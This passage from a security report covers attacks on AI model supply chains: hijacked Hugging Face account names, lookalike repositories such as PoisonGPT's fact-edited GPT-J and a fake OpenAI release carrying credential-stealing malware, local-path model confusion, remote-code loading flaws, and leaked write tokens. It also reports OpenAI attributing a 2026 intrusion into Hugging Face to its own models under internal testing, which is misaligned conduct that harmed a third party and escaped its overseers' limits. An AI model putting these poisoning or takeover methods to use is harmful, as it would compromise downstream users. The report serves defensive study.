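Google's catalogue is the Model Garden in Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform. A green check mark there means Google has verified that a Hugging Face model can be deployed on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano found several models that still had the check mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and published a model under the old model's name, containing code that opened a remote connection to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container that ran it. The container was dedicated and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

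They did the same with Microsoft's platform, Azure AI Foundry, where the code ran with the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that runs the deployed model. Saraf and Balassiano describe this as a first foothold in the user's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the demonstrations and don't report that any customer deployed either one.

The check mark on Vertex AI indicated that a model would run, but a customer could easily have taken it as a sign that Google trusted the publisher. In these cases, the publisher no longer existed.

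Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has begun scanning every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. It marks these models "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a similar change at Microsoft.

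The scan should catch most abandoned names before anyone misuses them, since most names probably stay free for a while. It may miss a name that is freed and re-registered between two scans, because the author would still appear to exist. Unit 42 doesn't explain whether Google also checks that the account still belongs to the same owner. The scan also protects only Vertex AI customers, not an engineer who calls `from_pretrained` with the same name on another machine.

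Saraf and Balassiano found another route through Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. Kaggle lists thousands of models from Hugging Face, and several of them had reusable names. They did not take over any of these names, so this part of their study shows exposure and not a working attack. A catalogue that fetches a model afresh for each user would pass on a hijacked version immediately. One that keeps its own copy would serve the original until it next updated from Hugging Face, and could then keep serving the hijacked version even if Hugging Face had removed it.

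### From a takeover to a poisoned model

Both teams demonstrated takeovers, and Unit 42 ran its own code on two commercial platforms. Neither team trained a model on hijacked data or published a backdoored checkpoint to see whether its users would notice. Saraf and Balassiano explain the risk with a hypothetical dental model that begins to give wrong diagnoses after a takeover.

Going from takeover to poisoning is still easier here than it was for web images, because the attacker isn't limited to a tiny share of the training data. Someone who takes over a model's name can upload weights that already contain a backdoor, so the victim doesn't need to train anything. The main constraint is that the replacement has to load in the same scripts and perform about as well as the original, or users will investigate. This seems feasible for an openly published model, because many people will already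 have copies of the original weights.

Blocking code execution, for example by leaving `trust_remote_code` off as Legit Security advises, would not stop an attacker from taking over the name. Unit 42's remote connections would fail if the platform ran no code from the model, but Unit 42 would still control the name.

The attack has been tested less on datasets than on models. Legit Security wrote that it also works on datasets, but explained and demonstrated it only for models. The claim is plausible because datasets and models are listed under the same account names, and Legit Security reports the same kind of redirect for both. The `datasets` library no longer runs loading scripts, so the main danger of a hijacked dataset for most users is now poisoned data.

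The larger unknown is how often the old names are still requested. Unlike Carlini's team, neither Legit Security nor Unit 42 published how many downloads the names it took over received. They showed that an attacker could have supplied the files, but not how many training jobs would have received them. Neither team reported finding any earlier malicious use of the method.

### Rules for retiring old names

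Legit Security advised Hugging Face to retire old names, as GitHub does. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular namespaces. That mechanism had not protected sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face said it had added the name to its blocklist by hand because of Legit Security's report. It didn't tell Legit Security whether it had changed the mechanism. It officially advised users to pin a specific revision, so that a download from a hijacked name fails.

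GitHub has the same problem but publishes its rule for reusing old names. GitHub's *Renaming an organization* warns that anyone can claim an organisation's old name and create repositories that override the redirects. However, GitHub permanently retires the combination of the old account name and a repository name if the repository had more than 100 clones, or more than 100 uses in GitHub's automation service, in the week before the rename. Repositories with an automation tool listed on GitHub's marketplace also qualify. For public container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, the threshold is 5,000 downloads.

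According to GitHub's *Username reference*, the repository rule also applies to personal accounts, and anyone who tries to create a retired combination of account and repository name gets an error. If Hugging Face had used this rule, a stranger could still have registered sberbank-ai but could not have reused the name of one of its heavily used old models there.

Retiring combinations of account and repository names seems a good compromise. The new holder of the account can still use any other repository name, and a published threshold lets users work out roughly which names are safe. Hugging Face hasn't said what it counts as popular, so an engineer who finds an old name in a script can't tell whether the company would stop a stranger from taking it.

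GitHub's rule still leaves gaps because it is based on one week of activity. A repository with 80 clones that week isn't protected by its clone count, even if a few important pipelines depend on it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined links to MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 (about 15%) pointed to GitHub accounts whose names appeared to be free. This figure may overstate the danger, because the test checked only whether each account existed, and GitHub may have retired some of the old combinations of account and repository name.

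Hugging Face has shown no public sign of adopting a similar rule. Saraf and Balassiano discussed the problem with the company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), using data collected until December 2025, also report in *Your Space is My Zone* that Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts. They recommend that hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does.

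Hugging Face may have quietly made its internal mechanism stricter for the most popular accounts while leaving other names open. None of these studies tested for that, and the documentation doesn't settle it. In the forum reply about renaming, from summer 2026, the writer notes that Hugging Face promises a redirect when an owner renames a single repository, but could find no statement of what happens to an organisation's old name or how long a redirect from it lasts. Hugging Face's *Changelog* has no entry on retired names between 28 May and 30 June 2026, but those five weeks are weak evidence about the years before.

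### New holders and shared web addresses

Name reuse can also harm the person who registers the name. Gu's team studied Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. An access token for a private Space remained valid for up to 24 hours, even if its holder deleted the Space and the account. If someone else then registered the account name and created a Space with the same name, the earlier holder could use the old token to access the new Space. Hugging Face has fixed several, but not all, of the problems the team reported.

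Spaces have a second problem, which retiring account names would not solve. Hugging Face gives each Space a web address made from the account name and the application name, joined by a hyphen. Both names can contain hyphens, so Spaces from two different accounts can have the same address. While both Spaces exist, Hugging Face adds random characters to the newer one's address. Once an owner deletes a Space, someone with a different account name can obtain its old address, and any website that still embeds that address will show the newcomer's application.

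Deletions are common. The researchers saw 5,069 Spaces disappear during 30 days in April and May 2025. They also found 152 websites that embedded Spaces, nine of which still pointed to deleted Spaces whose addresses a stranger could have claimed. They contacted eight of the nine. The search could not find every such site, so the true number is probably higher. People usually use Spaces in a browser, not as a source of training data, but the case shows that a hub can keep its account names distinct and still fail to keep them distinct in the web addresses it builds from them.

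### Abandoned storage buckets

Cloud storage has the same weakness. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in buckets, whose names form part of their web addresses. When an organisation abandons a bucket and its name becomes available, another customer can register that name. Links to the old files then lead to the new owner's bucket. This closely resembles domain expiry, but taking over a bucket can be even cheaper.

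watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, shows how many computers still ask for such files. Starting in November 2024, researchers at the security company registered about 150 abandoned buckets that had belonged to governments, companies and open-source projects. They spent a little over $400, including the cost of logging. Over two months the buckets received more than eight million requests.

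The requests came from the networks of government agencies, including NASA, and of armed forces, banks and universities. They were for software updates, unsigned precompiled programs and virtual machine images. A 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, linked to one of the buckets for a software patch. CISA removed the link after watchTowr reported it.

The researchers logged the requests but did not send anyone malicious files. As with the traffic to Carlini's domains, the total is not a count of victims, because a single machine that checks for updates every hour makes over a thousand requests in two months, and some software checks a signature before it installs anything. The company's list of requested files doesn't mention models or datasets, but it does show that abandoned addresses can stay in use for years, even at organisations with security teams.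 A training script that downloads its data from a bucket would be no better protected.

Amazon agreed to take control of the 150 buckets so nobody else can register those names. This dealt with the buckets in the study, but not others that owners abandon later. watchTowr expects the same problem with storage from other cloud providers.

An attacker can also claim a bucket name before its intended user does. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, found this flaw in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the library used a predictable default name. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who had registered the name first would receive the developer's model and would have about two and a half seconds to replace it before Google's service read the file.

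In Hadad's test, the replacement ran code when Vertex AI deployed the model. It also obtained credentials that gave access to files from other models in the test environment, including one complete set of trained weights. The attack worked only if the developer had not chosen a bucket and the default bucket did not exist yet. Even so, the developer could be a victim without having downloaded anything from a stranger, because the library sent their own model to the wrong bucket.

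The attack, which Hadad describes as model poisoning, replaced a 601-byte test model with a model file that carried code. Hadad didn't test whether a subtler replacement could change the model's predictions without the developer noticing. That would probably be harder, because the attacker would have only a couple of seconds to alter a model they might never have seen.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google fixed it. On 31 March, Google added a random part to the default name so that attackers could no longer predict it. On 15 April, it released version 1.148.0 of the library, which also checks who owns the bucket. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no attacks using the flaw.

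The ownership check is the more useful fix for other systems, because many names have to stay predictable. Nobody could use `northmoor/caption-base` if part of it were random. But the engineer's script can't verify from the name alone that the account still belongs to the people who published the original model.

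## Lookalike names and names that lead to the wrong repository

A script can download a stranger's files even if the real northmoor account keeps its owner and its files. The plant company's engineer might copy a misspelt account name from a tutorial, or the library might treat a local folder's path as the name of a public repository. A repository can also direct the library to a second repository that the engineer has never looked at.

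Typosquatting, or publishing under a name that resembles a trusted one, is older than model hubs. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) traces it to at least 2016, when Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelt names to three code registries for a bachelor's thesis. The packages ran on more than 17,000 machines, about half of them with administrator rights. Developers can also get a wrong name by copying it from a tutorial or from a language model, which sometimes suggests plausible names that don't exist until somebody registers them.

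### An edited model under a misspelt name

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the misleading account name EleuterAI, without the "h". They worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where a model came from.

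They made the edit with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method for changing single facts in a trained model. ROME treats part of a language model as a kind of lookup table, in which the internal pattern for a subject retrieves what the model has learned about it. It makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that the pattern for the first man on the moon retrieves a different name, and it is designed to change as little else as possible. The method requires no retraining or poisoned training examples.

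Huynh and Hardouin then ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that the two differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. A hub that used ToxiGen to screen uploads would therefore have accepted both. The result suggests that the edit did no broad damage to the model, but ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, so it had little chance of catching this edit. A test of historical facts might have caught it, but Huynh and Hardouin report no such test. Anyone who asked the model about the moon landing could have noticed the false answer at once, although a false answer to a rarer question might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

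The naming trick was the weaker half of the demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that it relied on users forgetting a letter, since Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page told visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but not that the model would give false answers. A script that fetched the model by name would not have displayed this notice.

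Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin had publicly said what was in it, so the case doesn't show whether the company would have found the edit by itself. Huynh and Hardouin published no download count. PoisonGPT is therefore best read as a demonstration that someone can edit one fact in a model and publish the result under a lookalike name. It is still unusual because it altered the model's weights, whereas most later lookalikes that researchers have exposed carried malicious code.

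### Fake organisations and missing badges

In 2023 very few organisations on Hugging Face had a verified badge. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) warned that users could not tell whether an organisation without a badge was genuine. The study also argued that squatting may be a bigger risk for models than for ordinary code packages, because every new leading model creates new opportunities for imitators.

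Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts that imitated Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, 23andMe and other well-known companies. Several of the accounts hosted models with malicious code. One was called facebook-llama, while Meta's real account for its Llama models is meta-llama. A repository in the fake account contained code that contacted an outside website if the user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. Meta used to be called Facebook, so people can easily believe the name is real, but "facebook" and "meta" are too different for a program that looks for misspellings to flag it.

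Another model was presented as coming from the retailer Alshaya Group. Loading it sent the user's environment variables (settings that often include access keys) to a stranger's server. Protect AI's scanner flagged the file, but Hugging Face's scan showed no warning when Protect AI checked.

Visitors to the website can easily overlook a missing badge. Protect AI also points out that a program fetching a model by name gets no indication of whether the organisation is verified. The engineer would have to check for the badge on the website before putting the name into the script. Pinning doesn't help someone who has copied the wrong name, because they will pin a revision of the impostor's repository.

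### How many lookalikes there are

In June 2025, Ningyuan Li, Yanjie Zhao and colleagues presented the first large study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They compared over a million model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and dataset names with those of the 100 most trending datasets. They also searched organisation names.

| | Examined | Lookalikes found | Share with stronger signs of harm or intent |
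|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% (suspicious and harmful characteristics) |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, based on a sample (signs of intentional impersonation) |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% (explicit malicious intent) |

About 0.15% of the models had a lookalike name. The stronger label applies to only about 164 of these models and 14 or 15 of the organisations. If the sample of datasets was representative, about 264 datasets showed signs of intentional impersonation. The researchers reported everything they found suspicious to Hugging Face.

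Li's team used a different standard for each row, so the last column doesn't show that datasets are four times as dangerous as models. Somebody can deliberately copy a dataset's name without meaning harm, for example to publish a cleaned version that people will recognise. "Explicit malicious intent" is a much stricter standard, so it isn't surprising that fewer organisations met it. The counts also leave out imitations of less popular models and datasets. None of the figures shows how many lookalikes had altered weights or how many people downloaded them.

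Intent is hard to judge from a name and a description. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) took a random sample from 640,482 ordinary code packages that earlier researchers had flagged for their names but not as malware. Of the 601 sampled packages still available, they judged 464 (77%) harmless and believed the other 137 were attacks whose publishers had not yet added anything malicious.

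Two researchers classified 200 of the packages separately and didn't always agree. Their kappa was 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, and then one of them classified the rest alone. The packages came from code registries rather than Hugging Face, so the 77% can't be applied directly to Li's models, but it is still a good reason to treat the 1,574 as candidates for investigation rather than as attacks.

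Many similar names have ordinary explanations. A developer may have copied a project to improve it, or built something different with a similar name. On model hubs, people also convert popular models to other file formats and keep the original name so that users can find them. For example, TheBloke's conversion of a Mistral model gets about 92,000 downloads a month. ConfuGuard, the detector that Jiang's team built, flagged a repository with the same model name under an account called TheBlock. The team called the copy suspicious but didn't report any malware in it.

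A publisher can also replace a clean file with a harmful one later. Jiang's team looked at 240 confirmed attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In 32 of them (13.3%), the malware appeared at least five days after the package's release, perhaps so that the package could gain users first. This figure covers only npm, but a model's owner can move `main` to a new commit just as easily.

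ConfuGuard therefore compares the meaning of names as well as their spelling, then uses details such as maintainers and descriptions to filter out harmless matches. In three months at a company that sells security scanning, it found 301 packages across several registries that analysts confirmed as threats. Only 63 of these contained malware, and eight contained vulnerabilities or other anomalies. The other 230 were "stealthy" cases, which analysts confirmed based on their judgment of what the publisher was planning.

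Analysts also marked 1,260 flagged packages as false positives, but that number includes stealthy cases they had not reviewed because such cases are hard to confirm. One of the company's customers complained that ConfuGuard had damaged its reputation by flagging its package, and the company added a list of exempt organisations. A hub that automatically blocked every similar name would probably receive many such complaints.

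### The fake OpenAI release

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in late April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an imitation was the top trending repository on Hugging Face.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's real model, openai/privacy-filter. The imitation's description was almost word for word the same as OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file from it. Running the file on Windows installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, that step failed without an error message.

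The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many of the downloads came from real people or how many of those people ran the file, so the download count doesn't show how many victims there were.

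The false popularity may have mattered more than the name. Top place in the trending list showed the repository to people who had not searched for it, so they could not have reached it by mistyping a name. Turning Open-OSS into openai takes four character changes, even ignoring capitalization, so it isn't a simple misspelling. ConfuGuard's spelling check looks for names at most two changes apart and would have missed this pair, although its comparison of meaning might have caught it. A comparison with the 100 most downloaded models, like the one in Li's study, could also miss an imitation of a model released only a week or two earlier.

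HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious loader in six repositories uploaded on 24 April under another account. The repositories had the names of popular models, but the account name didn't resemble that of any well-known organisation. The malware shares part of its network with an earlier attack through npm, so HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be connected.

Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the file on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, preferably wipe it, and replace every password and access token stored on it.

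Unlike PoisonGPT, this was a real attack on the public, but HiddenLayer doesn't report any altered weights or training data. The instructions were aimed at a person reading a web page, so a training script that only loaded the model's weights wouldn't have followed them. Many training machines also run Linux, where the theft would have failed. The thieves might have used stolen tokens to change other people's repositories later, but HiddenLayer reports no case of that.

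### Local folders with public names

In the cases so far, someone chose the wrong repository, but in model confusion the script's author means to load a local folder. The library instead reads the folder's path as the name of a public repository on the hub. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how this happens with `from_pretrained`, which accepts either a local folder or a hub name.

Suppose the plant company's engineer saves a trained model in a folder called `fernrun/caption-final`. A second script loads it with `from_pretrained("fernrun/caption-final")`, which works on the engineer's machine because the folder is there. A colleague then copies the code to another machine without the model, which is too large to keep with the code. When the script runs there, the library doesn't find the folder. Because the path has the same form as an account name followed by a model name, the library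 looks for a public repository with that name instead.

If nobody owns an account called fernrun, the script stops with an error. If a stranger has registered the account and published a model called caption-final, the script loads the stranger's model. The colleague may well believe the model is the company's, since the code is correct and worked for the engineer.

This works only if the path has exactly two parts, does not begin with `/` or `./` (which mark it as local), and contains only characters that Hugging Face allows in account names. The script must also not have set the option that limits loading to local files, and someone other than the company must control the matching account. Checkmarx says such paths are easy to find because developers tend to give their folders predictable names.

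If the script also sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the stranger's repository can run code on the machine. Checkmarx demonstrated this with a Fortune 500 company's official code sample, which expected a fine-tuned model in a local folder but did not include the model. The company fixed the sample within a day of Checkmarx's report.

Checkmarx didn't test whether users would accept altered weights. Fooling them might be harder than with an abandoned public name, because an attacker who has never seen a company's private model can't easily make a convincing copy. The plant company would probably notice if its caption model stopped recognising plants. An outsider running published code for the first time doesn't know what to expect, so a generic model that behaved almost normally could be more convincing to them.

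Model confusion resembles dependency confusion, a problem with code packages. HackerOne's *Slopsquatting* explains that some package managers compare a company's private registry with the public one and take whichever copy of a package has the higher version number. An attacker used this against PyTorch in December 2022. Model confusion works only when the local folder is missing, because `from_pretrained` uses that folder whenever it exists. This makes the attack less reliable, but for the same reason the script's author may never see the problem on their own machine.

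Checkmarx first reported model confusion to Hugging Face on 22 October 2025. Its researchers had registered several risky account names to keep attackers from using them, and Hugging Face temporarily locked the researchers out for breaking its rules. Other people already held some of the risky names. Checkmarx found no malicious activity under those names and couldn't tell why the holders had chosen them.

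The simplest fix is to write `./fernrun/caption-final` or the absolute path. If the folder is missing, the script fails instead of looking online. A developer can also set `local_files_only=True` for a single call, or the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` for the whole program. These settings stop new downloads, but the library can still use a hub model cached by an earlier run, so the explicit path seems the better choice. For large organisations, Hugging Face's security team suggested a paid service in which an administrator sets a list of approved models.

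Checkmarx advises against relying on an underscore or other special character in the folder name. Such a folder may be safe under Hugging Face's current rules for account names, but the company could change those rules.

### Repositories that refer to other repositories

Even a correctly spelt hub name can lead to a repository the user didn't choose, as the adapter in the plant job leads to its base model. A security check has to cover every repository the library loads from, and in 2026 researchers found gaps in this coverage in two of Hugging Face's libraries.

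One was Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. A developer can take a model from one repository and the code that runs it from another. Like Transformers, Diffusers is supposed to run such code only with `trust_remote_code=True`. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, reports that the check searched the model's repository even when the code was in the other one. The library then downloaded and ran the code without that setting (CVE-2026-44513).

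The same flaw affected people who loaded a model from their own disk. The check was inside the function that downloads a model, which the library skipped if the model was already on disk. A local copy could therefore run custom code without the user's permission, or bring in code from a hub repository. Anyone who downloaded a model first because it seemed safer had less protection.

In Diffusers 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed the flaw by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code, wherever the code comes from. All earlier versions are affected. According to OSV, upgrading is the only complete remedy. For anyone who can't upgrade yet, it recommends reading the code in the second repository before using it and checking local copies for unexpected Python files.

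The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) notes that Diffusers is downloaded about 7 million times a month. That figure measures the library's popularity, but many of the downloads are probably repeated installs by automated systems. In the case with two hub repositories, the victim also had to name the attacker's repository in their own script, so an attacker would still have needed a lookalike name or some other way to persuade them to do so.

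There is no public sign that anyone used the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the official record, includes a CISA assessment dated 14 May 2026 that lists no exploitation. HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), a page from a service that tracks such flaws, still did not mark the flaw as known to be exploited after a check of its sources on 26 November.

Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran found two related flaws in Diffusers and reported them to Hugging Face on 19 March. One involved a single repository that changed during the download. The library fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched everything else in a separate request. If the script named no revision, each request used the newest commit at the time, so the owner could change the repository between the two requests. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in their tests, which would make it very hard to target a particular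 victim. Pinning a revision would have prevented this, because both requests would have returned the same commit. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April, also fixed these two flaws.

A flaw in Transformers more closely resembles the plant job, where the engineer never types the second name. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a model's configuration file could name another repository. When a user loaded the model normally, the library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with all the user's permissions. A user who checked the first repository for Python files could have found none. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0.

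These fixes control when code from another repository can run, but they don't limit which base model an adapter can name. To know which weights the job will use, an engineer still has to open the adapter's configuration file and check who controls the account named there.

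## Content changed through stolen tokens or a breached registry

A script can download tampered files even if it spells the name correctly and the account still belongs to its creators. Suppose a developer at northmoor, which publishes the plant company's base model, leaves an access token in a notebook on GitHub. An access token is a string that a program sends to Hugging Face in place of a password. If this one allows writing, a stranger who finds it can upload new weights to `northmoor/caption-base`, and the hub will accept them as northmoor's. The engineer's script fetches the newest version, so it will download the stranger's weights.

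When an attacker uses a stolen token to change a repository's contents, the repository keeps its name, download count and any verified badge. An intruder in the hub's own systems might be able to make the same change without a user's token. In the published cases, people had this kind of access or could have had it, but none of the cases includes a confirmed change to a public model or dataset.

### Write tokens in public code

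In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens and reported 1,681 that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Of these, 655 allowed writing, and 77 of those could be used to write to an organisation's repositories. The other 578 could presumably be used to change only their owners' personal repositories. The study's total of 723 organisations covers any level of access, so it includes some whose repositories a stranger could have read but not changed.

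The leaked tokens gave write access to the accounts of several organisations, including Meta's Llama account, EleutherAI and BigScience Workshop, which published the language model Bloom. To prove the access, Lanyado created a model repository called "test" inside meta-llama. A stranger with one of the tokens could have published an edited model under EleutherAI's real name, without the misspelling that PoisonGPT relied on.

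Lanyado also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and presented this as a way to poison training data. Lanyado didn't alter any of the datasets or train a model on them. The download counts are a better guide to exposure here than for the renamed ai-forever account, because a change to a dataset in active use reaches everyone who requests the newest version.

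Lanyado told the affected users and organisations. Many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens the same day and removed them from the public code. Hugging Face also fixed a related flaw that let people download private models with older organisation-wide tokens, even though it had announced the end of these tokens. They no longer gave write access, so they posed a risk of theft but not of poisoning.

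Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan continuously for exposed tokens, then revoke them or warn their owners. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the company now runs the TruffleHog scanner on every upload and emails the user if it finds a working password or token. The email doesn't revoke the token, so the token can stay usable for as long as its owner ignores the warning.

### Tokens inside training data

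Truffle Security later ran its scanner, TruffleHog, over the public datasets on Hugging Face. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 gave write access and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation. The scan covered about 815,000 dataset repositories but finished without errors on only about 670,000, so the true numbers are probably higher. Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the problem, but it checked with the provider that each token still worked. The figures don't show whether the problem has shrunk since 2023, because Lanyado mostly searched code and Ayrey's team searched datasets.

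About 700 of the tokens had already leaked elsewhere when somebody scraped them into a dataset along with the surrounding text. The warning emails don't solve the problem, partly because they go to the person who uploads the dataset, who can't revoke a stranger's token. The token's owner may never have heard of the dataset. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens if they appear in a public repository of an Enterprise organisation, one on its plan for large customers, but that rule doesn't cover most of the leaks.

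Only 63 of the tokens had been leaked by their owners, but some of those owners had a lot of control over training data. One was an administrator of several organisations that publish data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. This person had left a write token in one of those organisations' datasets. Anyone who downloaded the dataset and noticed the token could have changed data that other teams train on.

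Copying also spreads tokens through applications. Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different leaked tokens and keys in 4,846 applications on three hosting platforms, and 125 of the leaks were of Hugging Face tokens. One of these tokens was for the Hugging Face account of the team at Replicate, another site that hosts AI models. It was in the container image of an official Replicate application and in the images of 76 other applications. Revoking the token would have disabled every copy, including the 76 that would have remained if it had only been deleted from Replicate's image.

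Gu's team found a different leak in AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official application for training models. Users copy AutoTrain into their own accounts and give it write access so it can upload the finished model. By default, it wrote a temporary access token to its logs, which anyone could read if the Space was public. If the owner had also turned on development mode, anyone with the token could control the running application. The researchers warned about stolen secrets and models, but someone who can rewrite a training program can also change the model it produces. They found 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain. That number is a poor measure of actual exposure, since only 15 of the public Spaces in development mode, counting all kinds of application, were leaking such tokens.

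Tenable (2025), a security company, found a Hugging Face token with extensive permissions in a public project's code. It asked the maintainers for a security contact in April 2025 and again in May, and proposed a change on GitHub to get their attention, but nobody responded. With no fix available, Tenable advised people to treat everything from three Hugging Face organisations (llms-lab, LongVa and Evo-LMM) as untrusted until the maintainers dealt with the problem.

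All three organisations were genuine, and the advisory doesn't report that anyone had altered their models. The advice still seems right, because a user looking at a recent upload couldn't have told whether it came from the organisation or from somebody with its token. The maintainers may have replaced the token since.

### An automated account that proposes changes

Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle models to the safer safetensors format. Its bot, an automated account, offers the converted file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that doesn't reach the repository's `main` branch until someone with write access accepts it.

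In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how an attacker could take over this service by giving it a malicious model to convert, then send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site. Gu and colleagues, who list the flaw among past incidents, write that it let attackers manipulate applications. That claim is stronger than what HiddenLayer describes, because a repository's owner still had to accept the changes.

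Many owners would probably have accepted the proposal, because it would have come from the company's own bot and offered a safer file format. HiddenLayer also found that an attacker could alter models that people submitted for conversion. This attack is more worrying than an unexpected proposal, because someone who has just asked for a conversion expects to hear from the bot.

An altered model could have arrived as a valid safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights. The owner could have caught the tampering by comparing the model's parameters before and after conversion, which should not change them. Few people are likely to make that comparison, because they use the service to save work.

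### Breaches at Hugging Face

A breach of the hub can expose many users' tokens at once. In 2024 Hugging Face said that someone had gained unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and might have seen some of the secrets stored there, such as the passwords and tokens that applications need to run. SecurityWeek reported that the company revoked the tokens among those secrets and notified the users affected. It also removed organisation-wide tokens, which makes it easier to trace an action to one person. It advised users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which they can limit to particular repositories and actions, so a thief can't change a model with a token that only allows reading.

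A more serious breach followed in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run code while processing it. The intruder then stole credentials and used them to reach several internal systems. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing internally on a benchmark of hacking ability.

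The `datasets` library no longer ran loading scripts for users, but a hub also has to open uploaded datasets itself, for example to show a preview. One of the two weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing was a loader that ran code from the dataset. The company closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

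Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a firmer claim about its own software, saying it had "verified" that its container images and published packages were clean. The difference makes sense because a company knows what its own packages should contain. The hub, however, holds millions of repositories that their owners constantly change, and Hugging Face can't easily tell a malicious upload from a legitimate one if both arrive with valid credentials.

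Hugging Face published a fuller account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, lists public models and datasets as unaffected. The intruder did gain write access to some of the company's source code. This matters because Hugging Face also publishes the libraries that load the models, and an altered library could interfere with any model a user loads. The company reviewed the code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected hashes.

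This is good evidence that the intruder did not poison anything, but nearly all of it comes from Hugging Face, the company that was breached. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists, but noze noted in late July that there was still no independent confirmation.

### When the registry's records are in doubt

None of the ownership checks from the earlier cases would help against a stolen token. Google's daily scan would find that northmoor's account still exists, and a rule against reusing old names has no effect on a name that never changed owners. A lookalike detector would find the name spelled correctly, and a verified badge would correctly identify the organisation.

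The stranger's upload would normally appear in the hub's history as a new commit. Somebody at northmoor could notice that nobody there had made it, undo it and revoke the token. Until then, a script that had pinned an earlier revision would keep receiving the original weights. The hub's records would be accurate in this case, except for the identity of the uploader.

With enough access, an intruder who controls the hub's servers could also change its records, such as the commit history, malware scan results or the hash shown next to a file. They couldn't give the altered weights the same SHA-256 hash as the originals, but they could replace the published hash with one that matches the altered weights. A downloader who compared the file with that hash would find no problem. A match with Hugging Face's list of expected hashes for its packages would therefore prove much less if an intruder could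 have edited that list.

Nothing suggests that the July intruder did any of this. To detect such a change, people would need to check the files against something the intruder couldn't reach, such as a signature whose key and records the registry doesn't control. An owner who still has the original weights can compare them with what the hub now serves. The plant company can do the same if it has kept a copy from an earlier run. A company that first downloads the model after a breach has no older copy, and if the owner no longer maintains the repository, there may be nobody left to check it.

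## How much poisoned material it takes to change a model

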